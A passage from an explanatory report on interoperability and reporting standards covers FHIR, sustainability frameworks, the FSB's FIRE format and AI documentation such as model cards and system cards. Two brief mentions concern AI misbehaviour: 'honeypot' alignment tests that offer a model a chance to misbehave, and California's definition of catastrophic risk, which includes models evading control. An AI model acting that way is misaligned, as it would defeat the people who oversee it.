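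In August 2011, Grieve argued in Health Intersections' *HL7 needs a fresh look because V3 has failed* (2011) that version 3 had not become the general solution HL7 wanted. Grieve still thought that people with enough skill and money could make it work, and that it was the best choice for some jobs, including CDA, its format for whole clinical documents. Some readers disagreed, and in a summary of their comments, Health Intersections' *v3 has failed?* (2011), Grieve judged the case for failure only slightly stronger than the case against.

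Grieve was not neutral, since he had drafted a replacement that same month. The US National Library of Medicine had no such stake, and its *Health Data Standards and Terminologies* similarly attributes the limited American adoption of version 3 to its complexity and to the success of version 2.

The success of version 2 probably slowed the move to version 3 as much as version 3's complexity did. Hospitals already had working connections, so a vendor who rebuilt them in version 3 would have spent a lot of money on something customers barely noticed. Caristix, which sells tools for HL7 connections, wrote in 2011 that vendors had no real incentive to switch. The exceptions it saw in North America were American government incentives for using CDA and a push by Canada Health Infoway, a public agency. It also cited a complaint by the HL7 expert René Spronk that the work had concentrated on modelling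 and lacked material for implementers.

### How FHIR is built

Grieve's replacement became Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), which is pronounced "fire" but is unrelated to FIRE, the financial format described below.

FHIR divides health records into small units called *resources*, each for one common thing, such as a patient, a prescription or an appointment. There are roughly 150 types. The same weight as a FHIR resource could look like this:

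```
{
  "resourceType": "Observation",
  "status": "final",
  "code": { "text": "Body weight" },
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/501" },
  "effectiveDateTime": "2026-03-02",
  "valueQuantity": { "value": 72.5, "unit": "kg" }
}
```

A programmer can read most of this without a manual. The "subject" line links to a separate resource that holds the patient's name and date of birth, so the weight record doesn't have to repeat them. A real record would usually also include the code 29463-7 from LOINC, a public catalogue of medical measurements, so that French and American programs can both identify the number as a body weight.

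FHIR uses the same conventions as ordinary websites. Each resource has its own web address, and a program can fetch a patient's weights with a request such as `GET /Observation?patient=501&code=29463-7`. The Web Map Service works similarly, but FHIR returns data instead of a picture. Web developers already have tools for sending such requests.

The designers kept each resource small by including only the elements that most existing systems already supported. Anything rarer goes into an *extension*, which includes the address of its definition so that a recipient can look it up. Countries can narrow the options with profiles. STAC, the catalogue for satellite images, later used much the same design of a small core with extensions.

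HL7 also tested drafts in public. In September 2012 it held the first FHIR *connectathon*, where programmers from different organisations try to make their software exchange records. HL7 uses the results to revise the text. It also gives each resource a maturity level. To reach level 2, a resource must have worked between at least three independently developed systems. To reach level 5, it must also be in use in at least five production systems, in more than one country.

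Agreeing on meanings was still difficult. In Health Intersections' *Question* (2014), a reader told Grieve that complexity was "not going to go away" and that FHIR seemed to be another way of dividing up the same problem. The reader had a point, since two hospitals can still record smoking habits or allergies in different ways within the same FHIR resource. But FHIR made the common parts of a record easy to send, so hospitals could start with the parts they agreed on. Under version 3, they had to adopt the model before they could send anything.

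### A mandate for a format already in use

American rules on FHIR came in stages. In 2015 the federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) required certified record systems to have an interface through which other programs could get patient data. It didn't name a format, and many vendors chose FHIR. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 then called for interfaces that outside programs could use without special effort.

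ONC carried out that part of the act with a rule it finished in spring 2020. HFMA's *21st Century Cures Act* (2020), a summary by an association of hospital finance managers, explains that the rule covers certification and information blocking (practices that obstruct access to health records). To be certified, developers had to offer an interface based on FHIR Release 4, the first release with parts that HL7 had promised to keep backward compatible.

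By then FHIR had already spread. TechTarget's *Market Leaders Drive Certified Health IT FHIR-Enabled API Adoption* reports an analysis that found FHIR-enabled products in wide use across the country in 2019, though hospitals in the southwest and mountain west lagged. Another 7 percent of hospitals and 11 percent of clinicians could have gotten FHIR by upgrading to a product their current vendor already sold. ONC later remarked on how much adoption happened before the rule fully took effect.

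According to EHRIntelligence, 95 percent of developers met the 31 December 2022 deadline to supply the required interface to their customers. That figure doesn't measure how often anyone uses the interface. ONC then turned its attention to the customers, about 5,000 hospitals and more than 500,000 clinicians.

When ONC named FHIR, the standard already had a stable release, a national profile and a group of vendors whose products worked with it, so the rule mainly had to bring in the remaining vendors. The American map standard SDTS, by contrast, became compulsory before it had an approved profile or a finished test. The government also deserves some credit for FHIR's earlier spread, because in 2015 it had required the software to have an interface but left the choice of format to the industry until a clear choice emerged.

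Certification also limits what developers can rely on FHIR for. MITRE's developer guide, *ONC Certification Program*, says that uses covered by the required interfaces are much more likely to be widely supported. An app that shows patients their own test results will probably work with most certified systems, but the developer of one that needs unusual data may have to negotiate with each vendor. The 2020 rule specified a particular version of FHIR, and HL7 has since published Release 5.

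Senders in health care usually gain when a particular exchange works, but they don't always gain from exchange being easy for everyone. A hospital may want another hospital to read a patient's file correctly and still be reluctant to make it easy for the patient to leave. Its software vendor may like that switching to a rival means losing years of records. Congress thought the problem serious enough to pass provisions on information blocking. Unlike in self-reporting, the data itself rarely embarrasses the sender.

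### Why companies might report on themselves anyway

According to a well-known argument, companies will publish comparable figures without being forced to. Suppose investors know that three companies have environmental records worth 9, 5 and 1 out of 10, but not which company has which. They treat each as a 5, the average, so the company with the 9 gains by publishing its record. Investors then know that the other two average 3, so the company with the 5 gains by publishing too. Investors can now infer that the last company has the 1, even if it publishes nothing.

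The argument works only if investors can trust the figures and compare them. If each company can choose its own measure, the company with the 1 can publish whichever makes it look best, and investors can't tell that it is the worst. That company has good reason to oppose a common format, or to support one that leaves many options. Companies with good records want a common format with few options, but they have to pay to campaign for it while their rivals block it.

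### The sustainability frameworks and their merger

A *sustainability report* describes a company's environmental and social performance. In the 2010s companies had many measures to choose from, and several private bodies had written frameworks for what the reports should contain.

| Body | What it wrote | Main readers | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | Standards on a company's effects on the environment, people and the economy | Anyone affected | Stayed separate |
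| CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project | A yearly questionnaire on climate, water and forests | Investors and corporate customers | Stayed separate |
| Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) | A framework for environmental information in annual reports | Investors | Joined the merger in January 2022 |
| International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) | A framework for combining financial and other information in one report | Investors | Merged with SASB in June 2021, then joined in August 2022 |
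| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | Measures for each of 77 industries | Investors | Merged with the IIRC in June 2021, then joined in August 2022 |
| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | Eleven recommended climate disclosures | Investors, lenders and insurers | Disbanded in October 2023, after a successor standard absorbed its recommendations |

A company might gather similar data several times, for the CDP questionnaire, a report to GRI standards and a TCFD section in its annual report. Investors comparing two companies in the same industry often found that one used SASB's measures and the other GRI's.

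Large investors pressed for a simpler system. In January 2020 BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, asked the companies it invested in to report under SASB's standards and the TCFD's recommendations. In September 2020 five of the bodies (CDP, CDSB, GRI, IIRC and SASB) published a joint statement about working towards a single system.

The IFRS Foundation brought several of them together. More than 140 jurisdictions already required its accounting standards, so regulators knew how to write them into law. In November 2021, at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, the foundation announced a new International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). By August 2022, CDSB, IIRC and SASB had merged into the foundation, bringing their staff and texts with them.

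Those three bodies could merge fairly easily because they were all writing for investors. They differed over which measures to use, but a merged board could keep SASB's measures as industry guidance and base its climate standard on the TCFD's recommendations. This compromise preserved nearly everyone's earlier work, as in the modem case of 1998.

The ISSB issued its first two standards in June 2023, one on general requirements (IFRS S1) and one on climate (IFRS S2). ESG Today's *IFRS Says 36 Jurisdictions Are Moving Towards Using ISSB Sustainability Reporting Standards* reports that the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body of securities regulators, then called on its members to build the standards into their own rules. The ISSB can't require companies to report, so its standards become mandatory only when a government or regulator adopts them.

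### The bodies that stayed separate

GRI stayed out mostly because it writes for a different reader. Suppose a chemical plant legally discharges a substance that reduces the number of fish in a river. The fishing villages downstream lose income, but the company faces no fines or lawsuits, and its profits are unaffected. Under GRI's standards, the company should report this if the harm is significant. Under the ISSB's standards, it has to report the discharge only if the discharge could reasonably be expected to affect the company's own prospects. A merged standard would have had to either drop the information the villages need or require companies to include it in their reports to investors.

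In March 2022 GRI and the IFRS Foundation agreed to coordinate their work programmes, in a division of labour similar to the one between ISO and the Open Geospatial Consortium. CDP also stayed a separate organisation, because its main product is not a standard but the answers it collects each year. It has since aligned its climate questions with IFRS S2, so a company can use much of the same work for both.

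Some governments also kept separate standards. The European Union's cover both a company's effects on the world and the world's effects on the company. The US Securities and Exchange Commission wrote its own climate rule. According to Linklaters' *Countries adopting ISSB standards*, it acknowledged the rule's similarities to the ISSB's standards but declined to accept reports prepared under those standards as an alternative. A regulator that accepts someone else's standard gives up some control over later changes.

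### How many jurisdictions use the ISSB standards

In June 2025, the IFRS Foundation (2025) counted 36 jurisdictions adopting or otherwise using the ISSB Standards. The foundation's *IFRS inaugural jurisdictional guide* defines "adoption or other use" broadly enough to include countries whose own rules are "informed by" the standards. XBRL International's *Global adoption map shows ISSB Standards gaining ground* (2025) explains that the 36 also include countries still drafting their rules. The foundation publishes a full profile once a country has settled its approach, and it had done so for 17 of the 36. Fourteen of those, fewer than two in five of the 36, aimed for full adoption, while two covered only climate and one was more selective.

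Since then some countries have become more cautious. Brazil was one of the earliest adopters, and reporting became mandatory there for periods from 1 January 2026. According to S&P Global (2026), the securities regulator lifted the requirement in June 2026, before companies had filed their first compulsory reports. OneStop ESG says companies can now "comply or explain", meaning that they either report or give their reasons for not doing so. New Zealand plans to adopt the climate standard with local modifications, but it wouldn't be mandatory until 2033. The EU has cut the number of companies that must report under its own law, and the United States has proposed rescinding its federal climate rule.

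This is hard to imagine happening with FHIR. If the US repealed its FHIR requirement, most hospitals would probably keep using the interface because their apps and partners depend on it. Brazil's decision shows that a company loses much less if it stops reporting on itself once the duty ends. The company bears the costs of reporting, while most of the benefit goes to investors, who are spread across thousands of funds and can't easily bargain over it. The ISSB did make real progress by reducing the number of frameworks, but a common standard for self-reporting doesn't sustain itself the way a widely used exchange format does.

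### FIRE and its fields

Banks also have to report *operational incidents*, which include cyberattacks, software failures and power cuts that harm a firm's operations. Each regulator has developed its own form for these reports, so a bank with offices in ten countries may have to describe the same cyberattack on ten different forms while its staff are trying to stop the attack.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which had also set up the TCFD, tried to solve this. It coordinates national financial authorities, but its decisions are not binding. It published a plan in April 2023, then spent 18 months designing a common format with regulators and firms. FSB (2024) is the draft it released for comment, and FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025) is the final version.

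FIRE defines 87 fields in four groups:

- **Reporting details:** who is sending the report, to which authorities, and whom they can contact.
- **Incident details:** what happened and when, how the firm discovered it, and what the firm has done so far.
- **Impact assessment:** how severe the incident is, which services it disrupted, and how many customers or payments it affected.
- **Incident closure:** the causes, the lessons, and the planned repairs.

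A firm reports in up to three phases. It sends the initial report when an incident meets an authority's conditions for reporting. One or more intermediate reports may follow until the firm has resolved the incident, and the final report contains the findings of its review. An unofficial guide to the format, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, counts 19 essential fields in the initial phase, 33 in the intermediate phase and 48 in the final one. The FSB made fewer fields essential at first because a firm knows little at that point and should spend its time on the response.

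Suppose that an attacker sends a bank employee a fake email, obtains a password and copies the records of 50,000 customers. The bank's reports might contain these values:

| Field | Initial | Intermediate | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident status | Open | Resolved | Closed |
| Incident type | Blank | Data breach | Data breach |
| Bank's own severity rating | Severity 3 | Severity 2 | Severity 2 |
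| Standardised severity | Low | High | High |
| Customers affected | Blank | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Cause | Blank | Blank | Phishing |

FIRE records an incident's type separately from its cause, which many existing forms confuse. They list "phishing" as a type of incident, next to "data breach". But phishing is how the attacker got in, and the breach is what happened, so two regulators could file the same incident under different headings and both be right. In FIRE the type describes only the event, which the bank may know within hours, and the bank can add the cause after its review.

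The two severity fields address the problem in the earlier example, where two AI incident databases graded different things. The bank keeps its own rating, so "Severity 2" can still mean whatever its manual says. The standardised rating runs from "nil" to "extreme" and depends on observed impacts, so an authority can compare it across banks. But the bank assigns both ratings, so one that wants to seem better run than its rivals can pick "medium" where another would pick "high". The common scale makes this easier to spot but does not prevent it.

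The FSB did not set common meanings for every field. Its working group looked for an existing scheme to classify types of financial firm and judged none suitable, so FIRE lets each authority use its own scheme and has the sender name the scheme next to the value. A program can read the field, but it needs a mapping to determine whether one country's "credit institution" is another's "bank".

### What FIRE leaves to national authorities

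FIRE leaves authorities to decide which incidents firms must report and how quickly. Authorities also choose which of the 39 optional fields to use. They can make optional fields compulsory, translate field names and add guidance for the free-text fields. An authority can also adopt only part of FIRE, or none of it.

A system that claims full alignment must include all the essential fields, use FIRE's lists of permitted values and add no fields of its own. The ban on extra fields matters because each addition would give firms in several countries another form to learn. However, the FSB suggests that firms can use the free-text incident description to meet an authority's unusual requirements. This keeps the layout common, but software can't easily compare the extra information because it is written as prose.

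The FSB argues that FIRE could help even if no authority adopted it, because firms could use it as a hub for translating between national forms. If 30 banks each wrote their own mapping to ten national forms, they would need 300 mappings. With FIRE in the middle, they would need 30 into it and ten out of it, or 40 in total. The Global Financial Markets Association, a trade body for large banks, agreed that firms would gain something before authorities adopted FIRE, but expected the gain to be limited (GFMA, 2024). It was more worried about partial adoption. If some countries adopted FIRE and others kept their old forms, banks would have to build processes for FIRE on top of their existing formats.

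The October 2024 draft of FIRE had 99 fields, 51 of them optional, according to the FSB. The final version has 87 fields, 39 of them optional, so the number of essential fields stayed at 48. The consultation drew 16 responses from banks, insurers, asset managers and market operators. FSB (2025) reports that respondents broadly supported FIRE's objectives. The FSB changed its text on confidentiality and legal liability in response to the consultation.

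The concerns about confidentiality and liability help explain why banks support a format that makes their failures comparable. FIRE reports go to regulators, not the public, so customers can't use them to choose a safer bank. A bank's main fears are that a report might leak, reveal a weakness to attackers or be used as evidence against it. Sustainability reports, by contrast, are public, and a company that files a poor one can lose investors.

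### Use since publication

Regulators in three countries had brought FIRE into their own rules by late 2026, all by adapting their existing arrangements. BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary for supervisors, stresses that authorities can adopt the format in full or in part.

Singapore's central bank put key elements of FIRE into its incident template and changed its reporting process from 1 February 2026, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026). India's securities regulator followed on 24 August with a circular that aligned its cyber incident portal with FIRE (SEBI, 2026). Brokers, stock exchanges, mutual funds and others can now report in stages, but the existing deadlines still apply (Outlook Money).

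The United Kingdom published its rules on 18 March 2026, and they take effect a year later. The three regulators they cover will share one form. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) says a firm will make a single submission whichever regulator the report is for, and the regulators will review the policy two years after it starts.

Regulators in the three countries can use the same fields and still receive reports at different times. Suppose hackers break into a financial group, and its stockbroker in Mumbai and its bank in London discover the breach at the same moment. The broker must report within six hours of detecting it. UK regulators expect the bank's report within 24 hours of the bank deciding that the incident meets the UK threshold. If that decision takes ten hours, the London report is due 28 hours after the Mumbai one. FIRE lets a firm send one report to several authorities only if they are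 all at the same phase, so differences in deadlines would often prevent this.

The British consultation is the best evidence so far of what firms want from a common format when they have to report on themselves. PRA's *PS7/26* (2026), from the regulator of banks and insurers, describes the 35 responses. Firms supported alignment with FIRE and with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has its own incident forms and already applied when the FSB finished FIRE. Eight asked whether one report could serve two regulators. Firms that already have to file several versions of the same report would be expected to want this, since a shared form saves them work without requiring them to disclose anything new.

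The firms were much less keen on the content. Six called the data required in the first report extensive and burdensome, and six thought that 30 working days after an incident was too short a deadline for the final report. The PRA removed some fields, made others optional and merged the three reports into one that firms update. It kept the deadlines, although it allows another 30 working days in complex cases. Firms disagreed about thresholds. Several wanted fixed numbers like those in the EU's law, because they feared that judgement would lead to over-reporting, while others wanted to decide entirely for themselves which incidents to report.

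These objections don't show that firms were trying to hide anything. Staff restoring a payment system have more urgent work than filling in forms, and the FSB gives the same reason for its short initial report. But a regulator can't easily tell an honest complaint about workload from a wish to reveal less, because both lead to a request for fewer fields.

The British rules also leave out near misses, as the regulators confirmed after ten respondents asked about them. This makes the reports easier to compare, since every record describes an actual disruption. But regulators get no report of an attack that a bank stopped just before the theft, which might have shown the same weakness as a successful one. Legislators who write reporting duties for AI incidents must also choose whether to include near misses.

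It is too early to judge FIRE by results. Singapore and India have used their revised forms for less than a year, and the UK's new form isn't in use yet. Nobody has shown that a report filed in Mumbai can be converted into one for London without losing needed information. The FSB plans a workshop in 2027 to compare experiences, where participants could usefully record one incident in every national version and see which fields carry over.

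## 2018–2026: competing ways to document AI systems

AI developers write two kinds of description. Dataset descriptions and lists of the software inside a product help other people use what the developer has made, much as one hospital's records help the next hospital. In a safety report, a developer tells the public or a regulator how risky its own model is, much as a company reports its own emissions. By the end of 2026, dataset descriptions and software lists were settling on a few common formats, but there was no common format for safety claims.

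### Datasheets and model cards

Electronics manufacturers supply each component with a sheet of its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that dataset creators do the same. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a datasheet has more than fifty questions, on motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Examples in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) include who funded the dataset and whether it is a sample of something larger. If the data is about people, the creator also states whether it came from them directly or through third parties.

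Other researchers proposed rival templates in the same year, including data statements for language data and "nutrition labels" that summarise a dataset in numbers. Datasheets also take a lot of work, because each one requires fifty written answers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* includes full datasheets for three popular datasets but introduces a shorter template for the rest, because full datasheets for all of them would have taken too much work.

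The equivalent for models is the *model card*, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, described as a record of one to two pages with nine sections:

| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and whom to contact |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses to avoid |
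| Factors | Groups of people, instruments and conditions that may affect performance |
| Metrics | The measures of performance, and the thresholds for decisions |
| Evaluation data | The test datasets, the reasons for choosing them, and how the developer prepared them |
| Training data | The same details, where possible |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups |
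| Ethical considerations | Ethical issues the developer considered |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns and advice |

Results by group matter because an average can hide a high error rate in one group. One of the two example cards describes a program that detects smiles. If such a program missed 2 percent of young women's smiles and 18 percent of older women's, a test with equal numbers of smiles from each group would show a 10 percent miss rate for women, though neither group has that rate.

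Mitchell and colleagues hoped that users would compare models using their model cards, but they let developers adapt the template's sections and withhold proprietary training methods.

Model cards became common, especially on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. They may also help developers attract users: *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 cards, found a moderate effect on how often people download a model. But developers did not adopt a common set of headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined the documentation of five leading models and 100 Hugging Face cards and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information alone. A person can work out that "Intended use" and "How to use" may cover the same thing, but a program that collects usage restrictions would need a mapping for all 97.

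### Two system cards from July 2026

A two-page card has little room for tests of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. OpenAI published a much longer *system card* with GPT-4 in 2023, and other laboratories published their own. A system card covers a model together with the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has section numbers as high as 8.17.9 and includes a virology test in section 2.2.4.1.

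OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 fifteen days apart in July 2026. The main parts that cover the same topics are below.

| Part | GPT-5.6, 9 July | Claude Opus 5, 24 July |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Three models at different prices | One model, an upgrade to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Rules the company applies | Its own Preparedness Framework | Its own Responsible Scaling Policy |
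| Dangerous capabilities | "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below "High" in AI self-improvement | No more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, an earlier model |
| Overall assurance | Safeguards for each model "sufficiently minimize" the risks | No new concerning alignment properties compared with Fable 5, which Anthropic rated "very low alignment risk" |

OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "very low" describe different things, so they don't show that Anthropic's model is safer. OpenAI's levels describe what the models could do or help a user do, while Anthropic's phrase describes the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. Anthropic also rated Opus 5 relative to Fable 5, so a reader needs the Fable 5 card to know what the rating means. The two incident databases that both had a "severity" field presented the same difficulty.

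The cards also differ in how much they cover. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, called OpenAI's card a light read that lacks much of what Anthropic puts in its cards. Even a long card can omit the basics. Anthropic's card for its June models is lengthy, but *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, lists their parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

Developers can also change how a safety result should be interpreted after publishing it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the alignment section six days later. The company clarified which tests it had built after training the model, and how training related to a "honeypot" test, which gives a model an apparent chance to misbehave. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A database that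 copied the results before the revision would lack these changes.

### Croissant

In 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and universities, published Croissant, a format for dataset descriptions that software can read. According to *Croissant* (2024), the format builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites already use to describe their contents to search engines, and specifies which properties are required, recommended or optional.

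A description has four layers. The first has the dataset's name, licence and creators, the second lists the files, the third describes the records and their fields, and the fourth adds details for machine learning, such as which records are for training and which for testing. A shortened description of an invented set of medical questions could look like this:

```
{
  "@type": "sc:Dataset",
  "name": "dose-questions",
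  "license": "CC-BY-4.0",
  "distribution": [{
    "@type": "cr:FileObject", "@id": "doses.csv",
    "encodingFormat": "text/csv" }],
  "recordSet": [{
    "@type": "cr:RecordSet", "name": "questions",
    "field": [{
      "name": "correct_dose", "dataType": "sc:Float",
      "source": { "fileObject": { "@id": "doses.csv" },
                  "extract": { "column": "dose" } } }] }]
}
```

A program that reads this can open `doses.csv` and load the "dose" column as numbers, without anyone writing loading code for this particular dataset. However, the program can't determine whether a dose of 5 means milligrams in total or milligrams per kilogram of body weight unless the author adds a field to explain it.

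*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) sets out an extension to Croissant for the kind of information in a datasheet. The contributors came from Google, Meta, NASA, Bayer and several universities, among others. Croissant's design, a small core with an extension, resembles that of FHIR and STAC.

Some biomedical datasets are still hard to describe, because hospitals often can't upload patient data to a public repository and the files come in many layouts. *Croissant Baker* (2026) presents a tool that generates descriptions for such datasets, partly so that they can meet emerging requirements for publication and review. The tool can work out the files and columns, but it includes responsible-AI information, such as how the data came about and whom it might harm, only if the user supplies it.

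### One model in two component lists

A *software bill of materials* (SBOM) is a list of the components in a piece of software, including those from other developers. When someone discovers a flaw in a component, a company can search its lists to see which of its products contain that component.

The two leading SBOM formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, started SPDX in 2010 according to *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025), or in 2011 according to *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025). OWASP, a software security non-profit, introduced CycloneDX in 2017. The US agency that set out what an SBOM should contain recognised both formats and a third, SWID, so suppliers had little reason to agree on one.

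*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) notes that SPDX is an ISO standard and CycloneDX is a standard of Ecma International, an industry association. It describes the two formats' core capabilities as comparable and says that organisations choose between them according to their priorities. It also argues that neither captures the full complexity of AI systems.

Both formats have since added fields for AI models. Suppose that a company describes its smile detector, SmileCheck, in each. The SPDX 3.0.1 version, without its administrative fields, might be:

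```
{
  "type": "ai_AIPackage",
  "name": "SmileCheck",
  "software_packageVersion": "2.1",
  "ai_metric": [
    { "type": "DictionaryEntry", "key": "accuracy", "value": "0.91" }
  ],
  "ai_autonomyType": "no",
  "ai_safetyRiskAssessment": "medium"
}
```

The CycloneDX 1.6 version has a section modelled on a model card:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "SmileCheck",
  "version": "2.1",
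  "modelCard": { "quantitativeAnalysis": { "performanceMetrics": [
    { "type": "accuracy", "value": "0.91" },
    { "type": "accuracy", "value": "0.82", "slice": "women over 60" }
  ] } }
}
```

The name, version and overall accuracy convert easily in both directions. The other fields cause trouble:

| Information | SPDX | CycloneDX | Effect of converting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy for one group | No separate field for the group | "slice" | A simple converter to SPDX drops the group and leaves two accuracies, 0.91 and 0.82, with no explanation |
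| Whether the system acts without a person | "autonomyType" | No dedicated field | Ends up in a general list of extra properties |
| Safety risk, from "low" to "serious" | "safetyRiskAssessment" | No dedicated field | Ends up in the same list |

A more careful converter could write "accuracy, women over 60" as the name of the SPDX measure. People could then read it, but a program that searches for "accuracy" might not find it. A safety rating in a list of extra properties has a similar problem, because other programs have no agreed way to interpret it. The conversion preserves the information people need to find a flawed component, but loses some of the information Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to show.

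Component lists have come close to convergence without a winner, since two formats need only two converters, but their AI fields have not. Official approval may not help those fields much, because the ISO version of SPDX dates from 2021, before the format had any. A contract that cites that version would require one without AI fields. Even for ordinary software, vulnerability scanners that read the lists can give inconsistent results.

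### Whom the laws and voluntary frameworks cover

Governments began to require documentation in 2025. The schemes differ in whom they bind and who sees the result.

| Scheme | Who must comply | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for *general-purpose models*, which can do many kinds of task | Companies that offer such models in the EU | Duties since August 2025, enforceable from 2026 for new models and 2027 for existing ones |
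| EU AI Act, duties for *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants | Mainly the companies that supply such systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | Since 1 January 2026 |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Since February 2025, with a new version from May 2026 |

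The EU postponed the high-risk duties through the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The first would otherwise have applied from August 2026. The European Commission proposed the delay partly because the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. The delay avoided the mistake of the SDTS mandate, which began before its first profile was ready. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on the schedule described in SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

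Companies can meet those duties by following a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. One of its three chapters covers transparency. The chapter's first measure, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), relies on a standard form. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* specifies who may see each item, and in how much detail:

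| Item | EU AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | To two significant figures | A range, such as 50–100 billion | The same range |
| Computation used in training | To two significant figures | To the nearest power of ten | Nothing |
| Energy used in training | To two significant figures | To two significant figures | Nothing |
| Intended uses | Full description | Full description | Full description |
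| Hardware needed to run the model | Nothing | Nothing | Full description |

Developers give firms that build on the model the items meant for them without being asked. Authorities have to request theirs, and the AI Office must state a legal basis and purpose when it does so. Developers don't have to publish any of this information. The form is easy to convert into a database because many items are tick-boxes, dates or numbers with fixed units. It has no field for safety test results because a separate safety chapter covers the most advanced models.

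The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must prove in another way that it meets the EU AI Act's transparency duties. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list, but the Act still applies to any general-purpose models they offer in the EU.

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The act covers *frontier developers*, those that have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

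All frontier developers must publish a report with seven simple items, such as the release date, languages and intended uses, whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of *catastrophic risk*, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk means roughly a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious misconduct without supervision, or evading control.

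Large developers must also publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law lets them choose the thresholds. A system card meets the reporting requirement, and developers may redact trade secrets if they explain the redactions. The legislature wrote in its findings that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law doesn't specify a form, so developers can keep using their own terms, such as OpenAI's "High" and Anthropic's "very low". The law also separately requires reports of safety incidents.

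The Group of Seven (G7) large democracies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) turned the code's 11 actions into a questionnaire. It publishes the answers without checking them, according to its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* and its list of reports.

Twenty organisations answered in the first round. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* found that the broad range of participants sometimes made the reports hard to compare. Participants asked for a shared glossary and structured answers. They also strongly objected to any ranking, which they said could penalise honesty. The objection is reasonable, because a ranking of unchecked reports would reward the most flattering one, though a company with a poor record would make the same argument.

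Version 2.0 gives model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI the questions relevant to their respective roles. By the launch, more than 50 organisations had pledged to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By 19 November the list had 35 reports from 2026, including ones from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral AI and SoftBank had pledged but had no 2026 report listed, although SoftBank had reported in 2025.

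### How complete the published documentation is

The longest-running measure of AI companies' transparency is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the energy it used in training.

| Edition | Companies | Basis for the scores | Average out of 100 |
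|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that companies prepared for the index | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six | 41 |

The 2025 drop in the average score partly reflects changes to the index. The researchers changed many of the indicators, made some harder to satisfy, and added four companies with low scores. The nine returning companies averaged about 49, so the newcomers account for nearly half of the drop. Some of the decline does reflect reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that only 30 percent of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74 percent.

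IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data, computing power, and the use and effects of models after release were the least documented subjects. Companies tended to disclose evaluations of their models, but often without enough detail for others to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and a large overlap can inflate test scores.

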